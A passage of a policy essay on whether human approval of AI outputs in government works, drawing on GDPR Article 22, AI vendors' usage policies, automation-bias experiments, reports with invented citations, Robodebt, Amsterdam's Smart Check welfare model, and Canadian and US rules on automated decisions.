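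The wording of Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that under the package Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. That change may not survive, because a draft compromise among the member states appeared to remove it, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The next day, White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported that the European Parliament still had to settle its own position before negotiations could start. The existing article applies until the Parliament and the member states adopt an agreed text.

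### What the AI companies require

A government agency that uses a commercial model also has to follow the supplier's rules. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* lists eleven high-risk areas, including medicine, housing, employment, immigration status and public benefits. In these areas, a qualified person must "meaningfully review" a recommendation before anyone acts on it or gives it as advice to an individual who might rely on it. The reviewer needs the training or experience to evaluate the output, a licence where the law requires one, and the authority to change the recommendation. The affected person must also be told that AI was involved. Anthropic's earlier *Usage policy update* limited the high-risk rules to consumer-facing outputs and exempted dealings between businesses.

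The current rules still leave out most of the outputs discussed so far. They exempt internal drafting, research and summaries that are not the final recommendation, as well as work that doesn't advise or decide about a specific individual. For example, an official could use Claude for a pension reform brief without review under these rules, but would need review to use it to cut one pensioner's payment.

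Some wholly favourable decisions are also exempt. Where the law allows it, an agency may let the model grant a public benefit without review, but a person must review a refusal or a reduced award. This exemption makes sense for protecting applicants and giving them someone to challenge, but less so for finding errors, because a mistaken award costs public money and may also hurt the recipient if the agency later demands repayment.

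OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit automating "high-stakes actions in sensitive areas" without human review. These areas include essential government services, migration, education and credit. The corresponding rule in the 2025 version covered only high-stakes "decisions". The new wording also covers transactions, submissions and other steps, which matters now that AI agents can file an application or move money themselves. OpenAI separately requires that a licensed professional be appropriately involved in tools that give tailored advice for which the law requires a licence. But for other high-stakes actions, the policy doesn't specify who is competent to review them or what the review must involve.

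These rules are conditions of service rather than public law. Either company can cut off a customer that breaks them, but a person who unfairly loses a benefit can't enforce the rules as OQ could invoke the GDPR. The companies can also make exceptions. Anthropic may agree to different restrictions with some government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate, and OpenAI may exempt particular partners case by case.

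### The argument from accountability, step by step

The case for approval that does not depend on accuracy can be set out as follows.

1. Someone must answer for every public decision.
2. An AI system cannot answer for anything.
3. If a decision rests on an AI output that no person has approved, nobody answers for the decision.

Therefore, a person must approve every such output before anyone acts on it.

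Few people in a democracy would reject the first premise, but "answering" for a decision can mean explaining it, putting it right or being penalized for it. One person need not do all three. After a wrongful benefit cut, a caseworker may write the explanation, the department may pay the compensation and the minister may resign.

The second premise is true at least of penalties. A model can write a fluent explanation of a benefit cut, perhaps a better one than the caseworker's, but it has no money or office to lose. The company that built it and the department that uses it do have money to lose.

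That is why the third premise is the weakest. OQ's case shows that a court can hold an organisation responsible for an automated score without asking whether any employee approved it. A parliament could likewise make a minister answer for everything her department's software sends out.

A defender could reply that this kind of responsibility is too weak. When one of ten million automated letters ruins somebody, the minister who answers for them will say that the system failed and that she did nothing wrong. If she had approved the letter, the result would follow from something she did, and she would have had a reason to be careful. This seems right for decisions as large as a road charge or a pension reform, but the minister already approves those. It doesn't follow that someone must also approve each paragraph a chatbot drafted along the way, and for ten million letters the minister's approval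 could only be a formality.

### Taking the blame without control

An approver who can't really influence the outcome may still take the blame for it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. The control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water. Operators inferred its level from another tank, which stayed full while the reactor was losing water. They believed there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps. Early news reports blamed human error, and the plant's design and poor maintenance got less attention. A self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018,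 and the safety driver faced possible manslaughter charges. She may have been looking away from the road, but the software had also failed to recognise the pedestrian, and Uber's system had disabled the car's own automatic braking.

Elish also describes how formal rules can produce this result. Under aviation standards, an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a set amount of time to take over, so if the handover then goes wrong, the failure counts as the pilot's. Terms of service can have a similar effect. Anthropic's policy makes the qualified reviewer responsible for the accuracy of whatever is delivered or decided, so under the policy any wrong output that gets through is a failure of review. Oregon's pledge has the same problem on a smaller scale, because the reviewer of a low-risk document accepts the blame for any error after checking only the critical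 facts.

The comparison with accidents is inexact because the plant operators had to act quickly amid alarms, while a manager with a brief usually has hours and can decline to sign. It is fair to hold a manager like Morgan responsible, since she sees the prompts and can send the work back. The objection is stronger for an official who must clear hundreds of risk scores a day without access to the reasons behind them.

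The usual reply is that the institution should bear the duty, because only it can create the conditions for a real approval. A reviewer can't reduce her own workload or demand that a supplier explain its model. Spatola therefore wants agencies to check whether a task realistically allows scrutiny under time pressure, to monitor over-reliance once a tool is in use, and to make sure officials can override it in practice.

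But if the whole institution is responsible, each person in it can blame someone else. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called this the problem of many hands. Elish discusses Nissenbaum's example of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose faulty software gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The blame went to the manufacturer rather than the technicians, partly because the technicians had no way of seeing the fault and partly because investigators had months to work before the story became public. Even so, so many programmers and executives were involved that it was hard to say which of them was responsible.

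A release gate could deal with both problems by requiring approval from two named people. One would approve the output, and the other, more senior, would approve the conditions of review, including the reviewer's workload, training and access to sources. After a failure, the department would have to show that the reviewer had what she needed before it could blame her. If she had four minutes to check a brief that takes 20, the senior official would be responsible for the error. The reviewer would be responsible if she had the time, sources and expertise but signed without reading.

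## Whether reviewers catch the errors

A reviewer with the time, the sources and the power to refuse can still let a wrong output through. Governments have mostly written human review into their rules without finding out how often this happens. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that officials may override the algorithm, and seven require the human input to be "meaningful". None requires an agency to test whether people can oversee an algorithm before the agency starts using it.

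Green's first finding is that people mostly can't do what these policies require. Some of the evidence comes from officials at work. London police officers who checked the matches of a live facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they were. By contrast, American judges who receive an algorithm's estimate of a defendant's risk often detain defendants despite a recommendation to release them, and they tend to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Human discretion didn't reliably remove the errors in either case. Green notes an exception in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff who screen reports of child neglect overrode many of their algorithm's mistakes.

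The other finding is that a review requirement can shield flawed systems from blame. After police in Detroit arrested a Black man because of a wrong facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" detective work and said facial recognition had not failed. He had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Because the arrest also depended on a detective's work, the people who chose the system could blame the detective and keep the system.

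Green would put the burden of proof on the agency. Before using an algorithm in a high-stakes decision, the agency would have to argue in writing that an algorithm is suitable for the decision, that this one is reliable enough, and that the planned human oversight works. It would have to support the last claim with experiments, first with lay people and then with practitioners, and plan how to monitor the oversight afterwards. The agency would then publish its case, and it could not use the algorithm until the public or a democratically accountable body had approved it. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, city departments similarly need the council's approval to use surveillance technology.

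Most of Green's evidence concerns predictions about individuals, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, which a judge can't look up. It also predates the chatbots that now draft ministerial briefs. A manager reviewing policy advice can open the sources to check whether a cited study exists and what it found, and one who does should have a better chance of catching a factual error than a judge has of catching a bad prediction.

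### What professionals do with wrong advice

In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles, whose work resembles that of a benefits office. Each caseworker answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the rules for food stamps, which help poor households buy food. Thirty-one caseworkers worked alone, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with each question. The researchers had chosen in advance which suggestions would be wrong, so that the chatbot's accuracy ranged from 53% to 100%.

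For 35 of the questions, some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion. Caseworkers got 38% of these questions right without a suggestion, 73% with a correct one, and 18.5% with a wrong one. Accuracy fell most on easy questions, from 75% without a suggestion to 30% with a wrong one. Apparently, more than half of the caseworkers who would have answered the easy questions correctly on their own gave up the right answer.

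In the cost model, a reviewer is useful only if she stops wrong outputs clearly more often than right ones. This experiment doesn't show that the caseworkers did. They rejected 27% of the correct suggestions. They must have rejected at least 18.5% of the wrong ones, and probably more, since someone can reject a wrong suggestion and then choose another wrong answer. But their impressions of the chatbot's accuracy had almost no relation to its real accuracy (a correlation of 0.04), and they followed good and bad chatbots about equally often.

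An official might do better than these caseworkers. Gosciak and colleagues asked them not to look anything up, and more than a third failed an attention check. The researchers kept those who failed in the main results because caseworkers also have competing demands on their attention at work.

Experience only partly protects reviewers against AI errors. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, each with a rating from an AI system. The researchers had made 12 of the ratings wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of cases correctly when the AI was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%, so even they misjudged more than half of the cases the AI got wrong.

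Wrong advice from people can mislead too. In another experiment described there, people wrote all the advice, and the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made accuracy significantly worse under either label. A department that replaced its chatbot with a junior analyst would still face some of this problem, though the analyst probably wouldn't make the same mistake in ten other departments.

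Bias is harder to catch than a wrong rating, because each biased decision may look reasonable by itself. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, at the European Commission's research centre, asked about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a fair AI or a biased one. The professionals followed the recommendations in 55% of cases, whether the AI was fair or biased. The European Commission (2025) concluded that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it. A manager who approves a chatbot's briefs one at a time would have similar trouble noticing that it always puts road charges first.

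Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, found that 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, were better than a demographically similar sample of the public in nine countries at judging when to trust an algorithm. The cadets tried to identify a target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answers. Kahn and colleagues think that the cadets' training may explain the difference, but they can't prove it, and the cadets had volunteered for the survey.

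Rejecting correct advice can be as dangerous as following wrong advice. According to Kahn and colleagues, when the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, its combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that reading. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) therefore argues that any test of whether people catch AI errors must also measure whether they leave correct output alone. If an agency counted only the errors its reviewers stopped, a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

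### Hurry, high stakes and good models

The cadets answered before they saw any advice, which probably makes people harder to sway in either direction. Some designers of AI tools likewise ask users for a provisional decision before showing the recommendation. Green considers this one of the more promising ways to improve oversight, but it may not be enough. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) describes research in which people engaged more deeply with an AI that gave only explanations than with one that also gave a recommendation, whether the recommendation came before or after their own first decision.

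In the guidelines by Helming and Marsh, Alex follows the same principle by listing the people with a stake in congestion before opening a chatbot. Alex's manager can't easily do this, because the manager receives a finished brief that already contains an answer.

Time pressure made people rely more on an AI's advice in a pathology experiment reported in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026). The 28 participants made estimates using the advice, both with and without a time limit. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the AI's figure, where 0 means not at all and 1 means all the way. The average was 0.48 without the limit and 0.54 with it. This small increase doesn't by itself mean more mistakes, since moving towards good advice is sensible. More experienced participants moved less.

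*Raising the Stakes* (2025) found in an experiment that people with more at stake took longer to decide but, if anything, deferred more to the AI when it was wrong. This was a trend rather than a firm result, but it is a reason to doubt that people will check a minister's brief more carefully just because more depends on it.

Reliable tools also make reviewers less vigilant. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Suppose a manager reads 30 briefs a day and 5% are wrong. She sees an error or two every day. If a new model cuts the error rate to 0.5%, she sees one about every seven working days, and each day without an error gives her a reason to read the next brief faster.

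*The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that when a chatbot was wrong, users who reported more trust or familiarity were less accurate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that the strength of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. A department therefore can't safely assume that its reviewers will catch errors at the rate measured in radiology, or even in another department like it.

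### Whether the reviewer improves on the AI

These reviewers seem to do poorly when the AI is wrong, but a fair judgement must also include cases where it is right. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments that compared people working with AI against people and AI working separately. They measured differences in standard deviations so that they could compare tasks scored in different ways. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that this average shortfall combines a gain of 0.46 where the person was stronger than the AI with a loss of 0.54 where the AI was stronger.

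Most of those systems were not generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI with results from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. They again found that people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the figures, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the figures may be wrong. The 0.35 figure is also based on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments measured how the AI did alone.

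A release gate should be judged by comparing reviewed output with unreviewed output. The caseworkers in Los Angeles got 49% of the questions right on their own and 73% right with chatbots that were 80 to 93% accurate. The chatbots helped them considerably, but they would have done better still by copying every suggestion. Even when the chatbots were at least 96% accurate, the caseworkers got only 76% right.

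A defender of the gate could reply that the caseworkers could replace a right answer with a wrong one, whereas an approver who can only release or refuse a brief can at worst hold up a good one. This is true of a strict gate, but managers usually edit briefs too. A defender could also argue that average accuracy weights all mistakes equally, and that a reviewer who misses small slips might still stop a disastrous pension reform. That is possible, but experiments of this kind don't test it.

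Averages can also make a remedy look better than it is. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people gained more from AI when it explained itself, but Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more. Both can be true because, if an AI is usually right, anything that makes people agree with it more often will raise their average score, even if they become worse at spotting its errors. An agency that wants explanations to help its approvers should therefore measure how well the approvers do when the AI is wrong.

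### Where review helped

Reviewers add most when they know something that the AI doesn't, or can compare its output with the original. A participant in *Fault Lines* (2026), a study of AI in the British public sector, described a social worker who used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an assessment, then read the summary and found that it said something completely different. The participant said that the person concerned might not have received the right care plan if the social worker hadn't read it. This is one second-hand story, but it shows when review works well. The social worker had the assessment and could see the discrepancy without having to judge anything uncertain.

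The tool's design can also help. *Engaging with AI* (2025) compared several ways of supporting people who make decisions with AI. When the AI asked them reflective questions about its suggestions, they became more likely to follow it when it was right and less likely when it was wrong. Few remedies improve both. A warning that the AI makes mistakes, for example, might only make people reject more of its suggestions, whether right or wrong.

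Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results when people and AI divided the work than when they did not. They warn that this is an association, since the experiments with divided work may differ in other ways. For a ministerial brief, the finding suggests giving the reviewer a task she does better than the model, such as identifying who is missing from the list of people affected, instead of asking her to reread everything.

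### Official documents with invented references

Invented references are a simple test of human approval, because checking whether a study exists takes a few minutes and no special expertise. Several governments and their advisers have still approved documents that cited nonexistent studies.

In 2025 Australia's employment department published a review it had commissioned from the consultancy Deloitte of the system that automatically penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. After the report had passed through both organisations, Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte refunded part of its fee, and the department published a corrected version disclosing that Deloitte had used an OpenAI model. The disclosure confirms that Deloitte used AI,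 but not that the model invented the references.

Deloitte later faced similar complaints elsewhere. Paoli (2025) reports in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* that the firm's health report for a Canadian province cited several fake studies under the names of real researchers. According to Brake (2026) in *Watchdog says it can't investigate Deloitte over use of AI*, internal emails showed Deloitte helping to draft the province's response to the story. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report* that Western Australia asked for its money back in October 2026 over fake references and wrong sums in a report on universities.

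The mayor of Wellington, New Zealand, said AI had written "large chunks" of a Deloitte report on the city council's staffing. The report counted some staff twice and overstated expenses by $21.5 million, according to *Wellington Council's $435K Deloitte Report Had AI Writing* (Cross, 2026). Errors like these are worse than a false footnote because they can change the report's recommendation.

A presidential commission led by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., produced the White House's health report of May 2025. Journalists found errors in its references by looking them up and asking the supposed authors, some of whom had not written the papers. The government corrected the references and stood by the findings. It did not confirm that it had used AI, but The Washington Post found that some of the web addresses in the references contained a marker left by OpenAI's software, which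 is strong evidence that someone had.

In South Africa's case, the invented references appeared in a policy draft, which the government could still correct before anyone had to follow it. In *Fake citations, nonexistent studies*, Bhattacharya (2026) counts five times that AI errors have embarrassed governments.

Kennedy's department was soon in trouble again. On 23 June 2026 it issued funding notices for a $101 million programme to prevent teenage pregnancy. Grant recipients would have to teach "body literacy", which the department defined as understanding how a healthy body works. By law, three-quarters of the grant money must go to programmes that rigorous evaluation has proved effective, so the department cited seven articles as evidence.

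Two local governments and two non-profit organisations sued. One of their lawyers, Kate Talmor, looked up the articles and declared to the court that five could not be found as cited. Two appeared to be "completely made up", and three had titles similar to those of articles in other journals. Even the real articles did not support the policy, according to Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026). The department had cited one of them on adolescents' decisions, but it dealt with sexually transmitted infections among adults with several partners.

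In his 19 August ruling in *Hennepin County, Minnesota v. United States Department of Health and Human Services* (2026), Judge Christopher Cooper wrote that the cited studies appeared either not to exist or not to support the claims, and called this "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". He inferred from the type of error that AI was used, but the ruling doesn't establish this. His accompanying *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) blocked the new policy until the case ends but did not restore the grants that the department had already cancelled.

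Crosscheck overstates the ruling by summarising it as a finding that the department built its policy on citations that don't exist. The judge decided only that the plaintiffs were likely to win, and the citations were one problem among several. He also found the policy's terms too vague and noted that the department had not answered evidence that teaching only abstinence doesn't reduce teenage pregnancy. He might well have blocked the policy even if all seven articles had been real.

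### Did approval fail, or did nobody check?

People with authority released every one of these documents, but the errors probably got through because nobody had the job of checking the references, rather than because human approval doesn't work. Talmor had only seven articles to look up, and anyone in the department with a search engine could have done the same. In Wellington, the report's fine print warned that its assumptions needed validation and that nobody should rely on it for decisions. Deloitte could therefore leave the checking to the council, while the council could assume it had paid Deloitte to do it.

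The failure in the experiments was different, because the radiologists and caseworkers looked at every case and still accepted wrong advice. Requiring someone to look up each reference would probably have prevented most of the embarrassment in Canberra and Washington, and software can now do much of that work. But this requirement would not have helped a caseworker who saw a plausible wrong answer about medical expenses.

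The first reading still has some merit. If busy people predictably sign what they haven't checked, then skipped checks are how approval fails in practice, and a new rule telling people to check may fail the same way. Deloitte's record seems to support this, because complaints continued after the Australian refund, although the firm may have written some of the later reports before the refund. A stricter rule is more likely to work if someone also inspects the checking, for example by asking the reviewer which sources she opened.

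Public scandals can't show how often reviewers catch errors, because an error caught before release doesn't make the news. Suppose that 100 government reports written with AI contain invented references. If reviewers stop 90 of them and journalists expose the other 10, there are ten scandals and the reviewers' detection rate is 90%. If reviewers stop none and journalists expose one in ten, there are also ten scandals, but the detection rate is zero.

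A department can estimate its own detection rate by planting errors, as the experimenters did, and removing them before anything goes out. If it plants 20 and the reviewer finds 12, her estimated rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. With 100 planted errors and 60 found, the range narrows to about 50% to 70%. The planted errors should include wrong sums and missing options as well as false references, since a reviewer may be better at finding some kinds than others. Reviewers who know about the test will probably read more carefully than usual, so the estimate will be too high for ordinary days, but the extra care may be a good reason to keep testing.

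## Allocating public resources: approving each decision or approving the system

Planted errors measure how well a reviewer checks one file at a time. But a benefits office applies the same rule to thousands of people, and a fault in the rule may not show up in any single file. A government therefore has to choose whether to approve each decision, a sample of decisions, or the system that produces them.

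Approving each decision takes far more staff time than approving the system. Suppose an office plans to send 400,000 debt letters and checking one properly takes 20 minutes. Checking them all would take about 133,000 hours, or roughly 80 officials working for a year, while checking 20 would take one official a day. If the rule produces one wrong letter in four, a random sample of 20 has a 99.7% chance (1 − 0.75²⁰) of including at least one. If it produces one in 1,000, the chance is only 2%.

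Reviewing a sample of decisions can reveal a bad rule with little work, but it is likely to miss rare mistakes. Neither a sample nor a full review helps much if the reviewer only repeats the system's own calculation.

### Robodebt

Robodebt is the common name for an Australian government programme to recover supposed overpayments from welfare recipients. It began as a pilot in early 2015 and ran under several names until late 2019, according to Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits. The programme used simple automation, not modern AI, to compare two records and do a division.

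Recipients had to report their income every fortnight. Information Age explains that the Department of Human Services estimated each person's fortnightly income by dividing the yearly income in their tax records by 26. If the estimate didn't match what the person had reported, the system automatically raised a debt.

Suppose a student earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims no benefit. She then studies for the other half, claims a benefit, and correctly reports that she earns nothing. The system averages her yearly income of $26,000 to $1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of fortnightly income above $400, the system calculates that she was overpaid $300 in each of the 13 fortnights she claimed. It bills her for $3,900, although she owes nothing.

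Now suppose that another student secretly earns $2,000 in each fortnight he is on benefits and nothing in the rest of the year. His yearly total is the same as the honest student's, so he also gets a bill for $3,900, although he owes far more.

Averaging works for people who earn the same amount all year. Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report on the method for the official inquiry, points out in The Conversation that many people on benefits don't work standard full-time hours. Students are especially likely to get a wrong result because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

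Algorithms were already used to look for overpayments before Robodebt, as Field notes in *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*. But staff would look into a mismatch before raising a debt, and they could ask the employer for pay records. Robodebt removed that check and left recipients to prove what they had earned in each fortnight, sometimes years later.

Published totals vary, partly because they count different things. Information Age reports that 526,000 people received debt notices. Mortgage Business reports A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts raised against more than 400,000 people. According to The New Daily (2023), the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, or about A$2,000 each.

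The scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but a summary of the report by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme says the government persisted until November 2019, when it announced that it would no longer raise debts solely from averaged income. In 2020 it settled a class action and reduced all debts based wholly or partly on averaging to zero. The New Daily puts the settlement at A$1.2 billion.

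In July 2023, the Royal Commission led by Catherine Holmes called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, quoted this passage in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The commission also found that the scheme had traumatised people "on the off-chance they might owe money".

### What a case reviewer could have caught

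A reviewer who asked the student for her payslips would have seen that she earned nothing while on benefits, and would have cancelled the debt. So keeping the old check would probably have prevented much of the harm. But a reviewer whose job was to check the arithmetic would have approved the debt, because $26,000 divided by 26 is $1,000.

Neither reviewer could have stopped the unlawful rule, because an official reviewing one file can refuse that debt but has no authority to suspend a national programme. According to Information Age, raising debts in this way contravened the Social Security Act and "was known to be illegal".

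Appeals had the same limitation. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* says that the first tier of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions, rejected income averaging in numerous cases. Each decision could help the person who had appealed, but the scheme kept billing others by the same method. Before the launch, only the people who approved the system could have protected everyone.

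In a sense, the government approved Robodebt by choosing to introduce it, but the scheme should first have had to meet a condition, such as independent legal advice that the method was lawful, or a comparison of a few dozen averaged debts with real payslips. The approver would also have had to be willing to refuse. Holmes wrote in her preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), that whether the public service could prevent a similar scheme would depend on "the will of the government of the day". This is a good reason to involve someone outside the agency, as Green does by requiring public or democratic approval of an agency's case for an algorithm.

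### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to screen applications for social assistance, tested it for bias and then abandoned it. The model gave each application a risk score based on 15 pieces of information and passed those scoring above 0.56 to an investigator. It didn't reject anyone by itself, but investigators could demand bank statements, summon applicants or visit their homes.

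The city wanted fewer investigations, a larger share of them justified, and no bias against vulnerable groups. To test for bias, it had to choose a definition. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the first version of the model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
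| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures suggest a bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the last suggests a bias against Dutch ones. The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of unjustified investigations evenly across groups.

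It could not have equalised every measure of error. Suppose a model is equally accurate for two groups of 100 applications, finding 75% of those that need investigation and wrongly flagging 25% of the rest. If 20 applications in the first group need investigation, the model correctly flags 15 and wrongly flags 20, so 57% of its flags are wrong. If 40 in the second group need investigation, it correctly flags 30 and wrongly flags 15, so 33% of its flags are wrong. Someone has to make a value judgment about which of these inequalities matters most.

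The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, in repeat investigations that had no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly selected people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. The existing process was also biased, leading to more wrongful investigations of women than of men, and apparently fewer of non-Dutch applicants than of Dutch ones.

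The developers then changed the weight of each past case in the training data, and most of the gap between nationalities disappeared. But among people who needed no investigation, the model had already flagged full-time parents more often than others, and this difference grew.

The city ran a pilot on real applications in mid-2023. Lighthouse Reports found that the bias had changed direction. The model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. Investigations increased, but the chance that an investigation was justified barely changed.

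The city gives a more favourable account on openresearch.amsterdam. It reports that the model appeared to work better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but that the bias analysis was inconclusive. On either account, the city had not shown that the model was fair.

In March 2022 a citizens' panel recommended stopping the project, partly because it considered treating age as a sign of risk discriminatory. The developers responded by removing some variables and continuing. In November 2023 the responsible alderman, Groot Wassink, stopped the project because the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. The city council later agreed.

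### Setting a pass mark for a system

Smart Check resembles a release gate for a whole system, because the city chose its main fairness measure before the pilot and then refused to extend the model's use. But the pilot affected real applicants, so some people faced unjustified investigations before the city made that decision.

The test also had no clear pass mark. The 0.56 threshold determined which applicants to investigate, not whether the model was good enough to use. Neither account of the project gives a maximum acceptable gap between groups. The alderman required certainty, which no statistical test can provide.

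A city could instead set a numerical limit, for example that no group may be wrongly flagged more than 1.2 times as often as another. Checking whether a model meets the limit requires many cases. If a model wrongly flags 10% of men and 12.2% of women, a pilot needs about 3,200 men and 3,200 women to have an 80% chance of detecting that the rates differ at all, at the usual 5% significance level. Showing that the ratio exceeds 1.2 would take far more people.

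A smaller pilot will often be inconclusive, so the rule must specify in advance whether to stop or continue if that happens. Amsterdam stopped because it lacked proof, but a city keener on the savings could have continued after the same result.

### Canada's impact score

Article 22 of the GDPR protects people from certain automated decisions about them, but several governments also require approval of the system itself. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers federal systems that make or support administrative decisions about clients, such as whether someone gets a benefit or permit. The answers to a questionnaire determine how strict the requirements are.

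Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, updated in May 2026, has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about measures to reduce it, worth up to 77. If a department earns at least 80% of the points for reducing risk, the tool deducts 15% from the risk score. The result, as a percentage of the maximum, gives the impact level:

- Level I (little or no impact): up to 25%
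- Level II (moderate): 26% to 50%
- Level III (high): 51% to 75%
- Level IV (very high): 76% to 100%

The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* allows a system to make decisions without direct human involvement at levels I and II, but requires a person to make the final decision at levels III and IV. The government amended the directive in June 2025. The consultation draft for the amendment, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), kept this division. It also proposed that people review the output for accuracy at levels III and IV, and that departments record how often staff override a system. These records would help show whether the human decision is more than a formality.

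A small difference in the score can therefore determine whether a person must make the final decision. Suppose a benefits system scores 90 of 169 for risk, or 53%, which puts it at level III. If the department earns 62 of the 77 points for reducing risk, the deduction lowers the score to 76.5, or 45%. The system then falls to level II, where no person has to make the final decision. This may be reasonable if the safeguards work, but the points come from the department's own answers.

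The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. Not knowing the answer to a question about risk can therefore lower a system's impact level. Outside experts provide some protection against this by checking the questionnaire's answers. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* requires at least one expert to review a system at levels II and III, and at least two at level IV. The department must publish the experts' report or a summary of it before launch.

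The directive requires approval of a high-impact system as a whole, as well as of each decision it supports. In the 2023 text, a department's most senior official approves level III systems, and the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, approves level IV systems. The 2024 draft added approval by an assistant deputy minister for systems at the two lower levels.

Canada's immigration department (IRCC) uses models that automatically approve the eligibility part of some straightforward applications and send the others to officers, according to its *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions*. For work permit extensions, an officer still decides whether the applicant is admissible and makes the final decision, according to IRCC's *Automation tools to improve processing for work permit extensions and PGWPs*. A model that can't approve eligibility therefore abstains, which protects applicants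 from automatic refusals, but those whose files go to an officer may have to wait longer.

### The American and Australian rules

In the United States, the main rules for federal agencies' use of AI come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees them for the president. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces the Biden and Trump administrations' AI memos to the same decade of advocacy by civil society, industry and academics. The Trump memo, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (OMB, 2025), replaced the Biden one in April 2025.

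The memo's strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with legal, material, binding or significant effects on matters such as civil rights, health or access to government services. The rules apply even when a person is in the loop. The memo presumes that 15 categories of use are high-impact, including decisions about benefits and the detection of benefit fraud.

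Before using such a system, an agency must test it and assess its likely effects. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and a named official signs to accept the risk. The agency must then monitor the system, provide suitable human oversight and, when appropriate, offer people a timely human review and an appeal. Agencies had until April 2026 to document that they were following these practices, and must stop any high-impact use that doesn't comply. The official approves a use of AI, not each decision, and under the memo agencies decide what oversight is suitable.

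An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement if meeting it would make people less safe, weaken their rights overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency must normally publish a summary of its reasons. Pilot programs are exempt from the requirements if they are small and short, the chief AI officer certifies them, people can opt out where possible, and the agency follows the usual practices where practicable.

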